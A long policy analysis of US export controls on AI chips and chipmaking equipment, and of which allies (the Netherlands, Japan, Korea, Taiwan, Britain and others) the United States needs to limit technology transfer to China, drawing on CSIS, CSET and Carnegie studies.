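# Which allies the United States needs to limit technology transfer in AI and advanced computing

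## What technology transfer is, and why one country cannot stop it alone

Technology transfer is the movement of technical knowledge, people, goods or firms from one country to another. It may be legal, illegal or only loosely regulated. A student who earns a doctorate abroad and goes home to teach transfers technology, and so does a company that sells a machine and trains the buyer's engineers to run it. Since the late 2010s, the United States has tried to limit the flow of the knowledge, machines and chips behind artificial intelligence (AI) to China, and above all to its military and security services. Its broadest step, in October 2022, was to restrict sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips.

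Much of the technology the United States wants to protect is in other countries. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns. Firms in Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan hold other chokepoints, which are inputs that few suppliers can make and that a buyer cannot soon replace, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. The Netherlands, Japan, Germany and South Korea are allies, meaning they have a defence treaty with the United States. Taiwan is a partner, meaning it cooperates with the United States without one.

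### The channels

Knowledge moves mainly with people. *Untangling the Web* (Imbrie and Fedasiuk, 2020) estimates that the China Scholarship Council, a state body, sends 10,000 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers abroad each year. A smaller award, worth $6,000 to $10,000, is meant to encourage self-funded doctoral students to return to China or serve it from abroad. Talent programmes recruit established scientists. Start-up competitions such as the Chunhui Cup, which two Chinese ministries run, aim to find inventors abroad who might found a company in China.

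A Chinese buyer that acquires a foreign firm gets its patents, staff and trade secrets. Foreign firms may also hand over technology under pressure. In a 2018 poll by the EU Chamber of Commerce, 20% of European businesses in China felt compelled to hand over technical information to keep their access to the market, twice the share of the year before. Buying equipment also transfers technology, since a factory can use a lithography machine that it could not build itself. A company can also use AI chips without buying them, by renting time on them in a data centre in a third country. Finally, hackers can steal technology, and so can insiders who copy files.

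Of these, only theft is inherently illegal. Most of the rest is lawful and also useful to the host country. William Evanina, then head of the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, said in 2019 that "99.9% of Chinese students" in the United States were there legitimately. Hard cases often depend on whether someone concealed something. Federal agents arrested the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber in January 2020 on a charge of misleading two government funders about his ties to a Chinese talent programme, which was legal to join.

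Chinese officials regularly reply that Washington has stretched the idea of national security until ordinary study, joint research and trade count as threats, and that it does so to hold back China's development. Evanina's figure partly supports that objection to measures that cast suspicion on students by nationality, but the objection is weaker against a rule about one class of chip. Beijing has also warned third countries. CSIS records that as the Dutch government moved closer to the American controls, China's ambassador in The Hague, Tan Jian, said that China would not simply swallow it.

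Even a perfect American barrier would have left open most of the activity in three channels that Imbrie and Fedasiuk studied. Of the 2,500 students who won the self-funded award between 2014 and 2018, about two-thirds were outside the United States. About 61% of Chunhui Cup participants also came from other countries, as did the companies that received 65% of the $56.8 billion that Chinese businesses invested in foreign technology companies from 2014 on. Most of these people and deals transferred nothing sensitive, so the figures are a poor measure of how much China gained.

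### The legal tools

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before listed goods, software, knowledge or services go abroad or to named users. The simplest controls apply to listed products. For example, anyone shipping a chip above a certain performance to China needs a licence, whoever the buyer is. Other controls depend on the buyer. The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations, including the electronics company Huawei and the toolmaker Naura. Exports to them need a licence, which the department often refuses.

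The October 2022 rules also relied heavily on end-use controls, which cover unlisted goods because of what the buyer will do with them. An ordinary spare part needs a licence if it is going to a Chinese plant that makes advanced chips. For processors, the rules first defined "advanced" as 16 nanometres or finer. Controls on services require American citizens and companies to get permission before supporting such a plant, even if every machine in it is foreign. CSIS notes that both steps broke with precedent, because the United States had previously kept such controls for weapons of mass destruction and a few related uses.

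The United States uses the foreign direct product rule to claim control over goods made abroad with American technology, software or parts. The December 2024 version covers foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American integrated circuit, and it counts a circuit as American if it was made with American equipment. CSIS reads that definition as covering effectively every chip in the world. Most allied governments have no equivalent rule.

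People can also transfer knowledge to foreign nationals without sending it across a border, which American law calls a "deemed export". Under this rule, an engineer in Texas who shows controlled design data to a Chinese colleague in the same office has exported it to China. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or to most research intended for publication.

Much university activity therefore falls outside export law. Research security covers part of it through disclosure rules, visa checks and funding conditions that protect research from theft, hidden foreign obligations and military misuse. In investment screening, a government reviews foreign purchases of domestic firms, or of stakes in them, for security risks. Since January 2025, a US Treasury rule has also covered American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies.

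### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement is slow

Governments already coordinate controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, through the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996. Its 42 members include Russia but not China. The shared dual-use list has more than 1,000 items, according to a chapter the Arrangement's secretariat wrote for the WTO's *Wassenaar Arrangement on Export Controls for Conventional Arms and Dual-Use Goods*. Each member applies the list through its own law.

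The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text, *Initial Elements* (1996), requires consensus for every decision, so any member can block a change. The plenary that approves changes normally meets once a year, in December. A new technology can take up to three years to reach the control list, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. The United States, acting alone, wrote its chip controls and revised them three times between October 2022 and January 2025.

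Russia's membership has made matters worse since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that a Russian veto kept several proposed items off the list in 2025. The other members cannot expel Russia, because the Arrangement has no procedure for expulsion and creating one would require Russia's vote. Members still agree on uncontroversial items. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions new wording on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and paragliders, but does not mention AI chips.

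Even without Russia, the Wassenaar Arrangement would suit the American purpose badly. Under its founding text, the Arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states", whereas the chip controls single out China. Each member also decides its own export licences. If Japan refuses a sale, Italy may approve an essentially identical one and need only tell the other members within 60 days of doing so. Members of CoCom, the Cold War body that Wassenaar replaced, could block each other's exports.

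Governments have begun putting items blocked at Wassenaar on their own control lists. In September 2025 the European Commission added quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing circuits that Russia had kept off the Wassenaar list, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). The next update, which the Commission announced in September 2026, again included commitments beyond what the full Wassenaar membership had agreed, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). National lists are quicker, but they differ, and the Commission has warned that a trader could move a product to the member state with the weakest rule and export it from there.

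In CSIS's *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!*, William Reinsch, a former Commerce Department official who oversaw export controls, proposes a separate small agreement for each technology, signed only by the countries that make it. Few countries make advanced chip tools, so an agreement on those might need only a few signatories. The approach would be much harder for a product made in many countries.

### How a control by one country leaks

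Reinsch repeats a comparison made by one of his successors at the department, that controls by one country are "like damming half the river". The most direct way around such controls is backfill, in which another country's firms replace the sales that a control has stopped. bne IntelliNews' *US export controls on technology to China have failed and backfired* quotes a Federal Reserve Bank of New York report that found evidence that China bought more from non-American makers of similar technology after American controls. Delay also helps the buyer, because machines that arrive before a partner joins keep working afterwards. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, recounts that Japan restricted its chipmaking equipment in 2023, after a surge in exports of such equipment to China.

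A company whose home government restricts its exports may also serve the same customer from a plant abroad, and a foreign manufacturer may redesign its product without American parts so that American rules no longer apply. Reinsch saw such redesign beginning within months of the October 2022 controls.

A third leak is diversion, in which a trader in another country buys the goods lawfully and sends them on. Diversion can be large even when many governments join the controls, as Russia's war industry shows. President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine said in October 2025 that one Russian strike had used 549 weapon systems containing nearly 103,000 foreign-made components, from makers in the United States, Taiwan, Germany, Japan and elsewhere. WorldECR reports that the supply routes run through Hong Kong, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, among other places. Chatham House's *AI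 export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that when each country runs its own AI export controls, circumvention tends to happen in the gaps between them.

Meanwhile, the firms that obey the controls lose sales. In the New York Fed's study, Crosignani and Silva found that American suppliers subject to the controls lost $130 billion in market value, along with profits, jobs and bank lending. The $130 billion measures a fall in share prices, which reflect investors' expectations, rather than lost sales. Over the next three years, the suppliers formed no new supply relationships at home or in friendly countries to replace the old ones, according to the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that studies technology policy, uses an economic model to argue that, in the longer term, less revenue from China could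 reduce research spending and so shrink the lead the controls are meant to protect.

The foreign direct product rule depends on allies even though, on paper, it already binds their firms. American inspectors cannot search a warehouse in Rotterdam or Busan without the host government's consent, and the wider the rule reaches, the more a foreign manufacturer gains by designing American parts out of its products.

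A hypothetical example shows how much allies' participation can matter. Suppose Chinese factories buy 100 units of a tool each year: 50 from American firms, 40 from firms in allied countries and 10 from other suppliers, including Chinese ones. The tools are interchangeable and nobody smuggles. If only the United States stops selling, the factories are 50 units short in the first year. If the allies also adopt matching controls, which restrict the same items, users and services to the same degree, the factories are 90 units short.

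Suppliers outside the control then expand. If their original share of the market was *u* and their sales have grown by a factor of *g*, the shortfall is 100 × (1 − *u* × *g*) units. It reaches zero when *g* equals 1/*u*.

| | US-only control | Joint control |
|---|---|---|
| Share of supply outside the control (*u*) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Shortfall at first | 50 units | 90 units |
| Shortfall once outside suppliers have doubled their sales | 0 units | 80 units |
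| Growth that closes the gap | 2 times | 10 times |
| Time to close it at 30% growth a year | 2.6 years | 8.8 years |

The allies' participation less than doubles the initial shortage, but it makes the shortage last more than three times as long. If only the United States imposes the control, allied competitors gain 40 of the 50 sales that American firms give up, along with the research money those sales bring. This gives American companies a strong reason to want allies included and the allies' companies a strong reason to want to stay out.

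### Japan's controls on South Korea, 2019

Japan tried a control of this kind on its own in July 2019, when it tightened export rules on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers and screen makers needed: hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans silicon wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography; and fluorinated polyimide, a heat-resistant plastic. Exporters now had to apply for a licence for each contract instead of using a bulk licence. Japan cited lax Korean handling of sensitive goods, while press reports linked the move to Korean court rulings on wartime forced labour. South Korea looked badly exposed. In the first five months of that year it had bought 94% of its fluorinated polyimide, 92% of its photoresist and 44% of its hydrogen fluoride from Japan, according to industry data in The Daily Star's *The high-tech trade dispute rooted in Japan’s wartime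 history*.

In *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, Makioka and Zhang (2024) compared Japan's sales of the three chemicals to South Korea with its sales of similar products and its sales to other countries, before and after July 2019. Hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea fell by 96.8% in the first quarter under the new rules and were still depressed in 2021. South Korea's total imports of the chemical hardly changed, because more came from Taiwan and the United States. Some of the American supply may have originated in Japan, since Makioka and Zhang reported in an earlier summary of the work that Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to the United States rose after the controls.

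Japan's photoresist exports to South Korea showed no clear fall, but the controlled grade, for EUV lithography, made up less than 1% of the customs category by quantity, so a drop in it would hardly have been visible. Meanwhile, the value of South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium rose more than tenfold, mainly because the price per kilogram jumped, which suggests a switch to the expensive controlled grade. According to press reports, the seller was a Belgian joint venture of JSR, a Japanese chemical company, so a Japanese firm was supplying from Belgium a product whose export from Japan the Japanese government had slowed.

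Production also moved to South Korea. Four Japanese chemical makers' subsidiaries there sold 55.7% more in 2019–2021 than in 2016–2018, while sales at their parent companies in Japan fell for three consecutive years, by 10.3% in the third. Four Korean competitors raised their sales by 38.7%, with help from a government programme worth 7.8 trillion won (about $6 billion) over seven years. Makioka and Zhang call this part of their evidence only suggestive, because it rests on a few company accounts and demand for chip materials was rising anyway.

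The case is good evidence about a control that one country imposes alone. Japan had about as strong a market position as a single supplier can realistically have, and its firms still lost business to foreign plants, including some they owned. It is much weaker evidence about a joint control, because the United States, Belgium and Taiwan were all free to sell. Japan also had not banned any sales, and by December 2019 it was again granting three-year bulk licences for some photoresist sales.

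### The case against denial, whoever joins

Some critics accept this argument but doubt that allied cooperation solves the problem, because they think controls speed up domestic substitution. In their view, a Chinese chipmaker has little reason to try a local tool until controls stop it from buying the best foreign one. CEPA's *US China tech controls face problematic diagnosis* describes a study of controls on dual-use technology from 2007 to 2019, which found that the affected Chinese firms went on to produce more high-quality innovations. South Korea also turned to domestic production. Within six months of Japan's announcement, its trade ministry reported that a local company, Soulbrain, could mass-produce hydrogen fluoride pure enough for chipmaking.

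Allied participation makes this objection stronger. In the invented example, Chinese toolmakers gain few sales under a US-only control, because allied firms take most of the sales that US firms lose. Under the joint control, 90 units of demand go unmet, and Chinese toolmakers are almost the only suppliers left. If that captive market and state money let them grow by 60% a year instead of 30%, they would close the gap in about five years instead of nearly nine.

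The evidence does not establish that denying a country technology is self-defeating, though. A firm can innovate more than before and remain far behind. Beijing had also made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in its "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015, years before the controls of October 2022, so some of the effort that critics attribute to the controls would have happened without them. A joint control can delay a country's progress, and the length of the delay varies with the item. South Korea took months to purify a known chemical, while no other company yet sells a machine that matches ASML's EUV machine. Controls may delay the spread of AI models least. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that export controls cannot stop the most advanced AI from spreading.

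## How analysts have ranked partners for each technical area

Joint controls last longer than purely American ones, but persuading each partner takes time, and the partner may want something in return. The United States therefore has to decide which governments to approach first, and about which technologies.

### A score for each country

*Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, ranked partners separately for each goal. It began with 38 countries and jurisdictions that had both a defence treaty or looser security partnership with the United States and a national AI strategy or an announced plan to write one.

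They then set ten goals for cooperation on AI, three of which concern technology transfer, and gathered 84 indicators. Some measure a country's capability, such as its researchers, patents or chip factories. Others measure compatibility, meaning how well the country's interests, values and policies fit American ones. For each goal, the team picked between 5 and 15 indicators, combined them into a weighted average and named the six highest-scoring countries.

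| Goal | Top six, in the order listed | What raised a country's score |
|---|---|---|
| Protect research | Germany, Britain, Japan, Canada, France, Australia | Much advanced research; many Chinese students and professional associations |
| Screen investment | Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, France, Italy, Japan | Heavy Chinese investment in technology; membership of export control groups |
| Control chip supply | Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Israel, Singapore, the Netherlands | Large chip exports; modern chip factories; lithography machines |

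Twelve countries fill the 18 places, and only Japan is on all three lists. The lists differ mainly because of geography. Research is spread across the large university systems of Europe, Japan and the English-speaking countries, while Taiwan and South Korea together supplied 61% of the chips that China imported.

A high score also means different things on different lists. For research and investment, exposure to China raises a country's score. Australia had the fewest AI publications and patents of the six countries on the research list but the most Chinese students, at 128,498. Most indicators on the chip list measure what a country could withhold. An "optimal partner", as Imbrie and colleagues use the term, may be a country that China can learn a great deal from or a country that China depends on. The United States would ask the first kind of partner to guard its laboratories and the second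 to give up sales, which is usually the harder request.

The team acknowledged that some indicators were weak. It called the number of Chinese students a crude measure because few students knowingly take part in industrial espionage. Other indicators did not distinguish between the leading countries. All six countries on the research list had an FBI office, and all six on the investment list belonged to the same four export control groups. Those groups deal with weapons and dual-use goods, so membership is weak evidence of how well a government reviews company takeovers.

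### What officials said about their own governments

To measure willingness, the team sent a survey to officials from 27 of the countries and from the European Union. Fifteen officials from 11 countries and the EU answered, so more than two-thirds of the 38 had no answer of their own. Canada made the research list and the Netherlands made the investment list, although neither had replied. Britain's answer to whether its government worried about technology transfer was "don't know".

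Officials from every country that answered the survey expressed interest in working with Washington to prevent the transfer of sensitive technology, and 60% said their government already had policies to prevent it. But expressing interest in a survey does not commit a government to anything, and there were so few respondents that one official's answers could represent a whole country. The answers also had limited influence on the result. Japan is on the list for investment screening even though it answered "no" on coordinating such screening with the United States.

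Twelve of the fifteen officials said their country considered the United States a reliable partner on AI. The other three represented the EU, France and Germany, the first country on the research list. They called the United States a like-minded ally but had concerns about its reliability. Officials said the obstacles to cooperation included competition between their industries and American ones, weak American data protection and the American desire to "win" against China.

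### Testing the research ranking

A simple calculation illustrates how much a ranking of this kind can depend on one indicator. It uses five counts that Imbrie and colleagues published for the six countries on the research list: Chinese students, AI publications, AI patents, AI experts, and Chinese professional and technology associations. It does not reproduce the original scores, which covered all 38 countries and used the team's own weights.

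The counts run from 8 associations to more than half a million patents, so they need a common scale before anyone can average them. The usual method gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 1, and places the rest in between:

scaled value = (country's count − lowest count) ÷ (highest count − lowest count)

Germany had 27,765 Chinese students, France had the fewest with 24,788, and Australia had the most. Germany had 2,977 more than France, and Australia had 103,710 more than France, so Germany's scaled value is 2,977 ÷ 103,710, or 0.03. Germany scores 1 on associations because it had the most, with 46, twice as many as Canada, which was second. The table gives the average of the five scaled values, then the average of the remaining four when one count is left out.

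| | Britain | Japan | Germany | Canada | Australia | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five counts | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Without associations | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Without students | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Without AI experts | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Britain ranks first when all five counts are combined. Germany ranks first if students are left out, and Japan does if AI experts are left out. If the associations are left out, Germany drops from close behind Japan to just ahead of Canada. A sixth count, of computer science publications generally, overlaps with the count of AI publications. Adding it raises Germany to 0.58, above Japan's 0.56, while Britain stays first with 0.64.

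The counts that most affect the ranking are also among the least certain. The number of associations does not account for their size, their activity, or whether they have ever passed on anything sensitive. The team counted AI experts by searching LinkedIn for people with doctorates in computer or data science. It found 1,861 in Britain and 204 in Japan, but LinkedIn is much less widely used in Japan, so the true gap is probably smaller.

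Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan lead in every row of the table, although Canada ties with Japan, at 0.42, when patents are left out. The research list therefore works reasonably well as a shortlist, but it is a poor guide to which of the three a government should approach first.

### Why an average can hide a chokepoint

The chip supply ranking has a deeper problem that better data would not solve. It places the Netherlands last of the six countries. The Netherlands made 0.1% of the chips that China imported and had none of the world's capacity for making logic chips, the kind that process data. Yet it is home to ASML, the only company that makes EUV machines.

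One cause is a low threshold. The only indicator on lithography records whether a country makes machines that can print features of 130 nanometres or smaller, which the industry achieved around 2001. Japan and the Netherlands both get a "yes", so the data don't show ASML's monopoly.

The other cause is the averaging. If a factory needs ten inputs and country A makes all of one but none of the others, A's average share is 10%. Country B makes a fifth of each input, so its average share is 20% and it ranks higher. Yet the factory would close if A stopped selling, while losing B would mean finding a fifth of its supplies elsewhere. A country's importance as a chokepoint depends on the largest share it holds of any input the buyer cannot do without.

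Israel's place on the list shows the opposite error, because counting factories by location makes its cooperation look more necessary than it is. In the data, Israel has 7.1% of world capacity for logic chips, adjusted to give more weight to the most advanced, compared with 4.7% for South Korea. But the advanced factory in Israel belongs to Intel, an American company that Washington can regulate directly.

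Imbrie and colleagues understood the industry better than their scores suggest. Their written advice focuses on particular products and has aged better than their ranking. They advise Washington to work with the Netherlands and Japan on lithography, with Japan on several other kinds of chipmaking machine, and with Taiwan and South Korea on the sale of finished AI chips. They also mention Malaysia and the Philippines, which did not make their list but store and process many chips bound for China.

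### Adding willingness to the ranking

Chivvis, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy or Liability?*, relied on judgement instead of a composite score. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, they assessed seven treaty allies: Japan, South Korea, Australia, the Philippines, Britain, France and Germany. In each of eight areas of competition with China, including preventing unwanted technology transfer, they rated how important each ally is and, unless they judged it unimportant, how likely it is to help.

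An ally is "very important" for limiting technology transfer if it has significant advanced production and intellectual property in fields such as chips, quantum computing, AI or biotechnology. It can also qualify through its ties to China, such as factories there, Chinese investment in its technology industry or joint work with Chinese institutions. Japan and South Korea are the key allies, but analysts rate both only "somewhat likely" to help. Britain, Germany, France and Australia matter less, and mainly for chip design and quantum research. The Philippines is unimportant in this area.

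South Korea rates highly in the Carnegie analysis but is absent from CSET's research list because the two define their categories differently. CSET separated laboratories from chip factories, while the Carnegie category covers both, so the memory chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix lift South Korea's rating. The two analyses also treat investment differently. CSET looked at Chinese investment in partners' technology firms, while Chivvis and colleagues looked at allied investment in China's technology sector, where Japan, South Korea, Germany and France matter most.

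The Carnegie team calls its ratings subjective, and Australia's rating shows why. The summary table rates Australia "somewhat likely" to help prevent technology transfer, but the text describes it as "very likely" to continue working with the United States on the issue. The text also mentions that Australia ended several research programmes with China in 2019 and banned the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE from its 5G networks. A reader could take that record as strong commitment or give more weight to Canberra's recent efforts to repair relations with Beijing.

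The choice of countries is a larger limitation. The team included only allies that the United States has promised to defend, which left out Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. It also left out the Netherlands, the home of the maker of EUV machines, though it acknowledged that the country is significant for supply chains.

Chivvis and colleagues mainly explain why capable allies hold back. Allies fear Chinese retaliation, and they worry less than Washington does about what China will do with the technology. Germany's chip and car industries, for example, depend heavily on business with China. American behaviour also affects allies' willingness to cooperate. After President Trump imposed tariffs in April 2025, 77% of Japanese respondents in one survey doubted that the United States would defend Japan in a crisis, up from below 60% in earlier surveys.

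The team also considers a risk that scores based on patents and factories leave out. It warns that, to win an ally's support on China, the United States could offer more military protection than is justified and so raise its own risk of being drawn into a war. The team considers that risk low for Japan and higher for South Korea, because of North Korea.

A rating can also go out of date. Chivvis and colleagues judge South Korea less important for technology transfer than it used to be, because Chinese companies have caught up in some of its strongest fields. If a partner takes five years to persuade, it may by then have little technology that China still needs.

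### What partners' laws allow

A partner willing to limit technology transfer also needs the legal power to do so. In March 2025, Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of CSIS compared the tools available to the United States, China and the main US partners in chip technology. The table shows which tools each had at that date. "WMD" stands for weapons of mass destruction, which most export control laws were originally written to contain.

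| | Can it control goods beyond the international lists? | Does it list named users? | Which end uses can it control? | Which services can it control? | Does it claim authority over goods made abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes, the Entity List | WMD and advanced chipmaking, among others | Support for WMD and advanced chipmaking in China | Yes |
| Netherlands, Germany | Yes | No | WMD, some military uses, cyber-surveillance | WMD and some military uses | No |
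| Japan | Yes | Yes, for WMD and some military uses | WMD and some military uses | WMD | No |
| South Korea | Probably, since August 2024 | Yes, based on UN sanctions | WMD and some military uses | WMD | No |
| Taiwan | Yes | Yes | WMD | None in its export law | No |
| China | Yes | Yes | Any that could endanger its security or interests | Same as for end uses | Yes |

The partners come closest to the United States in controlling listed goods. EU law lets a member state add items for reasons of public security, and the Dutch government used that power for chipmaking machines in 2023. Japan relied on a foreign trade law first passed in 1949. South Korea had tied its list to agreements made in the international groups. It changed the law in August 2024 to allow for agreements among smaller groups of countries, but by March 2025 it had not used the change to restrict advanced chip technology.

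The gap is wider for controls on specific companies. EU countries have no export control list of foreign companies, so blocking sales to a particular Chinese chipmaker would require sanctions, which all member states must approve. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan do keep lists, but as of March 2025 none had publicly used them against Chinese AI and chip companies the way the United States had.

Some allies also have weak controls on services. Dutch and German engineers can generally help run an advanced chip plant in China without the permission an American would need, because their countries' service rules mainly cover work on weapons. South Korea and Taiwan partly address this problem with laws against leaking industrial technology. South Korean companies need approval to export technologies on a national list, and some Taiwanese staff who work on sensitive technology must pass a review before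 they travel to China.

No partner has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, so a company may be able to avoid a partner's export controls by moving production abroad, as Japanese chemical makers did after 2019. Allen and Goldston recommend that allies adopt such rules. China already has one, in a regulation that took effect in December 2024.

Most partners also avoid naming China. In 2023 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, described her country's policy as "country-neutral", with officials judging each application by the product, the buyer and the destination. German officials told CSIS that they could single out a country only through sanctions. Taiwan is a partial exception because it requires licences for 12 categories of chipmaking equipment bound for China.

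Neutral rules make a partner a less obvious target for retaliation and let it keep selling to ordinary Chinese firms. Allen and Goldston think these rules will fail for the same reason earlier American rules did. Before October 2022, the United States blocked sales of advanced chips to the Chinese military but allowed sales to commercial buyers, and front companies bought the chips for the military.

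### Why law is only part of the explanation

Allen and Goldston blame weak political will and enforcement as well as missing laws. Their best evidence comes from officials in allied countries, who told CSIS that after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, their governments used existing laws to impose restrictions they had previously thought would need new ones.

In March 2024, Bloomberg reported that the United States had asked Germany to stop Carl Zeiss from sending optical components for advanced chipmaking to China, and that the German government was reluctant. That July, Germany used its own trade law to control some equipment for inspecting and etching silicon wafers, which German officials said was meant to align with the American rules. Germany had the same legal power in both cases, so the law cannot explain why it was reluctant in the first case but acted in the second.

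Allen and Goldston conclude that allies already have "most or all" of the powers they need. This is convincing for machines and chips, which a government can add to a control list. It fits less well with their findings that European governments would need sanctions or new legislation to cover named users and foreign production.

Whether European governments could restrict services under their existing rules is also debatable. The US Commerce Department brought chips under its service rule by arguing that advanced chips could support weapons of mass destruction. Allen and Goldston say that European governments could read their own rules the same way and have made a political choice not to. A European official could answer that lawmakers wrote those rules for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and that these chips also go into phones.

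Allies can seem to lack the will to restrict technology transfer partly because they disagree with the United States about the danger. Former American officials have said that allied governments do not really understand why Washington imposed controls aimed at China, or how those controls serve a common security interest. When the United States announced worldwide limits on AI chip exports in January 2025 that would have restricted some EU countries, two senior members of the European Commission objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk".

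A government's willingness to restrict exports also affects how its officials apply the rules. The United States generally refuses applications to sell controlled AI chips to China. Japan did not adopt a similar policy for its controls on chipmaking machines, and Chivvis and colleagues say that it allows exports to China whenever possible. Two countries can therefore control the same machine but allow very different numbers to be exported. Similarly, EU law can oblige a member state to require a licence but cannot stop it from approving every application.

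Enforcement needs staff, data and penalties that deter companies. The American export control bureau received $222.4 million in fiscal year 2024, almost twice what Germany planned to spend on its export control office the following year. Germany's economy is only about a sixth the size of the American one, so the comparison does not prove that Germany does too little. American enforcement also has weaknesses. In March 2024 the head of the US bureau said that its staff still relied on systems from 2006 and 2008. Later that year the bureau fined the chipmaker GlobalFoundries $500,000, about 3% of the shipments' value, for shipping to a Chinese company on the Entity List.

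### Six questions for each case

These studies suggest that a partner's value depends on several interdependent conditions. Suppose one country makes 90% of a product but stops only 50% of its shipments to China, while another makes 50% and stops 90%. Each removes 45% of the supply. Averaging market share, law and willingness would hide this interdependence, because a high value on one could offset a value near zero on another. The cases that follow therefore answer the same six questions about each partner without adding up the answers.

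1. **What share does the partner hold?** The product has to be defined narrowly, because a share of a broad category can hide a chokepoint.
2. **Can China replace it?** Backfill from other countries and new production in China limit how long any control can work.
3. **Does the partner have the legal power?** A power over listed goods may be enough for a large machine. It is of little use against an engineer who gives advice, or a company that moves production abroad.
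4. **Can it enforce its rules?** Customs officers can check a few hundred large machines a year far more easily than millions of small chips or the daily work of a university department.
5. **What would it lose?** Lost sales are only part of the cost. China can retaliate, as it did in December 2024 when it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons.
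6. **Does it agree on the threat?** A government that shares Washington's view of the danger is likely to refuse licences and close gaps on its own initiative. One that acts only under pressure can meet the letter of an agreement and approve most of the sales.

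## University research: Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union

No country controls AI research the way the Netherlands controls EUV machines. A Chinese graduate rejected by one university can apply to a similar research group in another country, and a company that loses one academic partner can look for another. How well American research rules work therefore depends on where else Chinese researchers study and publish, and on what those countries check.

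### Where Chinese researchers study and publish

Imbrie and Fedasiuk counted the winners of China's award for self-funded doctoral students and postdocs, which gives a rough idea of where Chinese researchers study abroad. In 2014–2018, the United States hosted a third of the winners, followed by Australia (9.2%), Canada (8.8%), Singapore (7.4%), Britain (7.2%), Germany (6.7%) and Japan (5.2%). Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan together hosted 30%, and the seven EU countries in the data hosted another 19%, for a total of nearly half.

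The winners of Chinese start-up competitions are similarly spread across countries. About 55% of the winners of "Maker World", a contest in the city of Hangzhou with prizes of $30,000 to $700,000, studied or worked outside the United States, as did 61% of those in the national Chunhui Cup. Applicants must say how far their product has developed and which patents they hold. In 2018, 55 of the Chunhui Cup's 287 winners worked in digital information, the category closest to AI.

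Fewer than 2,000 people had won either competition, and few of them moved to China. Imbrie and Fedasiuk say they "lack sufficient evidence to judge the scope or scale" of transfer through the competitions. The award data cover every subject and may simply reflect where Chinese doctoral students already go.

Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that American and Chinese researchers wrote 2.5 times as many AI publications together between 2010 and 2021 as British and Chinese researchers, the next largest pair. The United States has about five times Britain's population, so Britain wrote about twice as many publications with China per resident.

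The best-known estimate of military links dates from 2018, when Alex Joske of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, calculated that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers abroad since 2007. About 500 each went to the United States and Britain, about 300 each to Australia and Canada, and more than 100 each to Germany and Singapore. In 2022 a group of European newsrooms led by the Dutch outlet Follow the Money found nearly 3,000 papers that researchers in Europe had written with Chinese military institutions since 2000. British universities had the most, followed by Dutch and German ones. Both counts include subjects far from computing and mostly cover the years before the current rules.

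American links with China have since weakened. Joint US–Chinese papers fell by 20% between 2017 and 2024 while Chinese science kept rising in the world rankings, according to a Quincy Institute report cited by Hu Dingkun (2026) in *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作*, an article in China's state-run *Science and Technology Daily*. The pandemic fell in the middle of that period, so security rules explain only part of the drop.

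### Britain vets individuals

Britain's main tool is the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS). Foreign students and researchers who want to work in a listed sensitive subject must get a certificate from the Foreign Office before they apply for a visa or start research. For doctoral work, the listed subjects include computer science and AI. The scheme is meant to stop research from being misused to develop weapons of mass destruction, their delivery systems or advanced conventional weapons. Officials therefore look for a military use, and a project's commercial value to China is not a reason to refuse.

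Citizens of the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Singapore are exempt. In 2025 the scheme approved 28,370 applications and refused 1,343, according to the UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026). The refusal rate was 4.5% overall, 4.0% for students and 7.3% for researchers.

Officials refused 13 people in 2016, 128 in 2020, 951 in 2021 and 1,104 in 2022, according to Technology Times' *Scientists students entry to UK refused amid China crackdown* (2023). Part of the jump in 2021 came from the government extending the scheme that year to cover researchers as well as postgraduate students. In 2022 officials refused 2.2% of about 50,000 applications, about half the 2025 rate.

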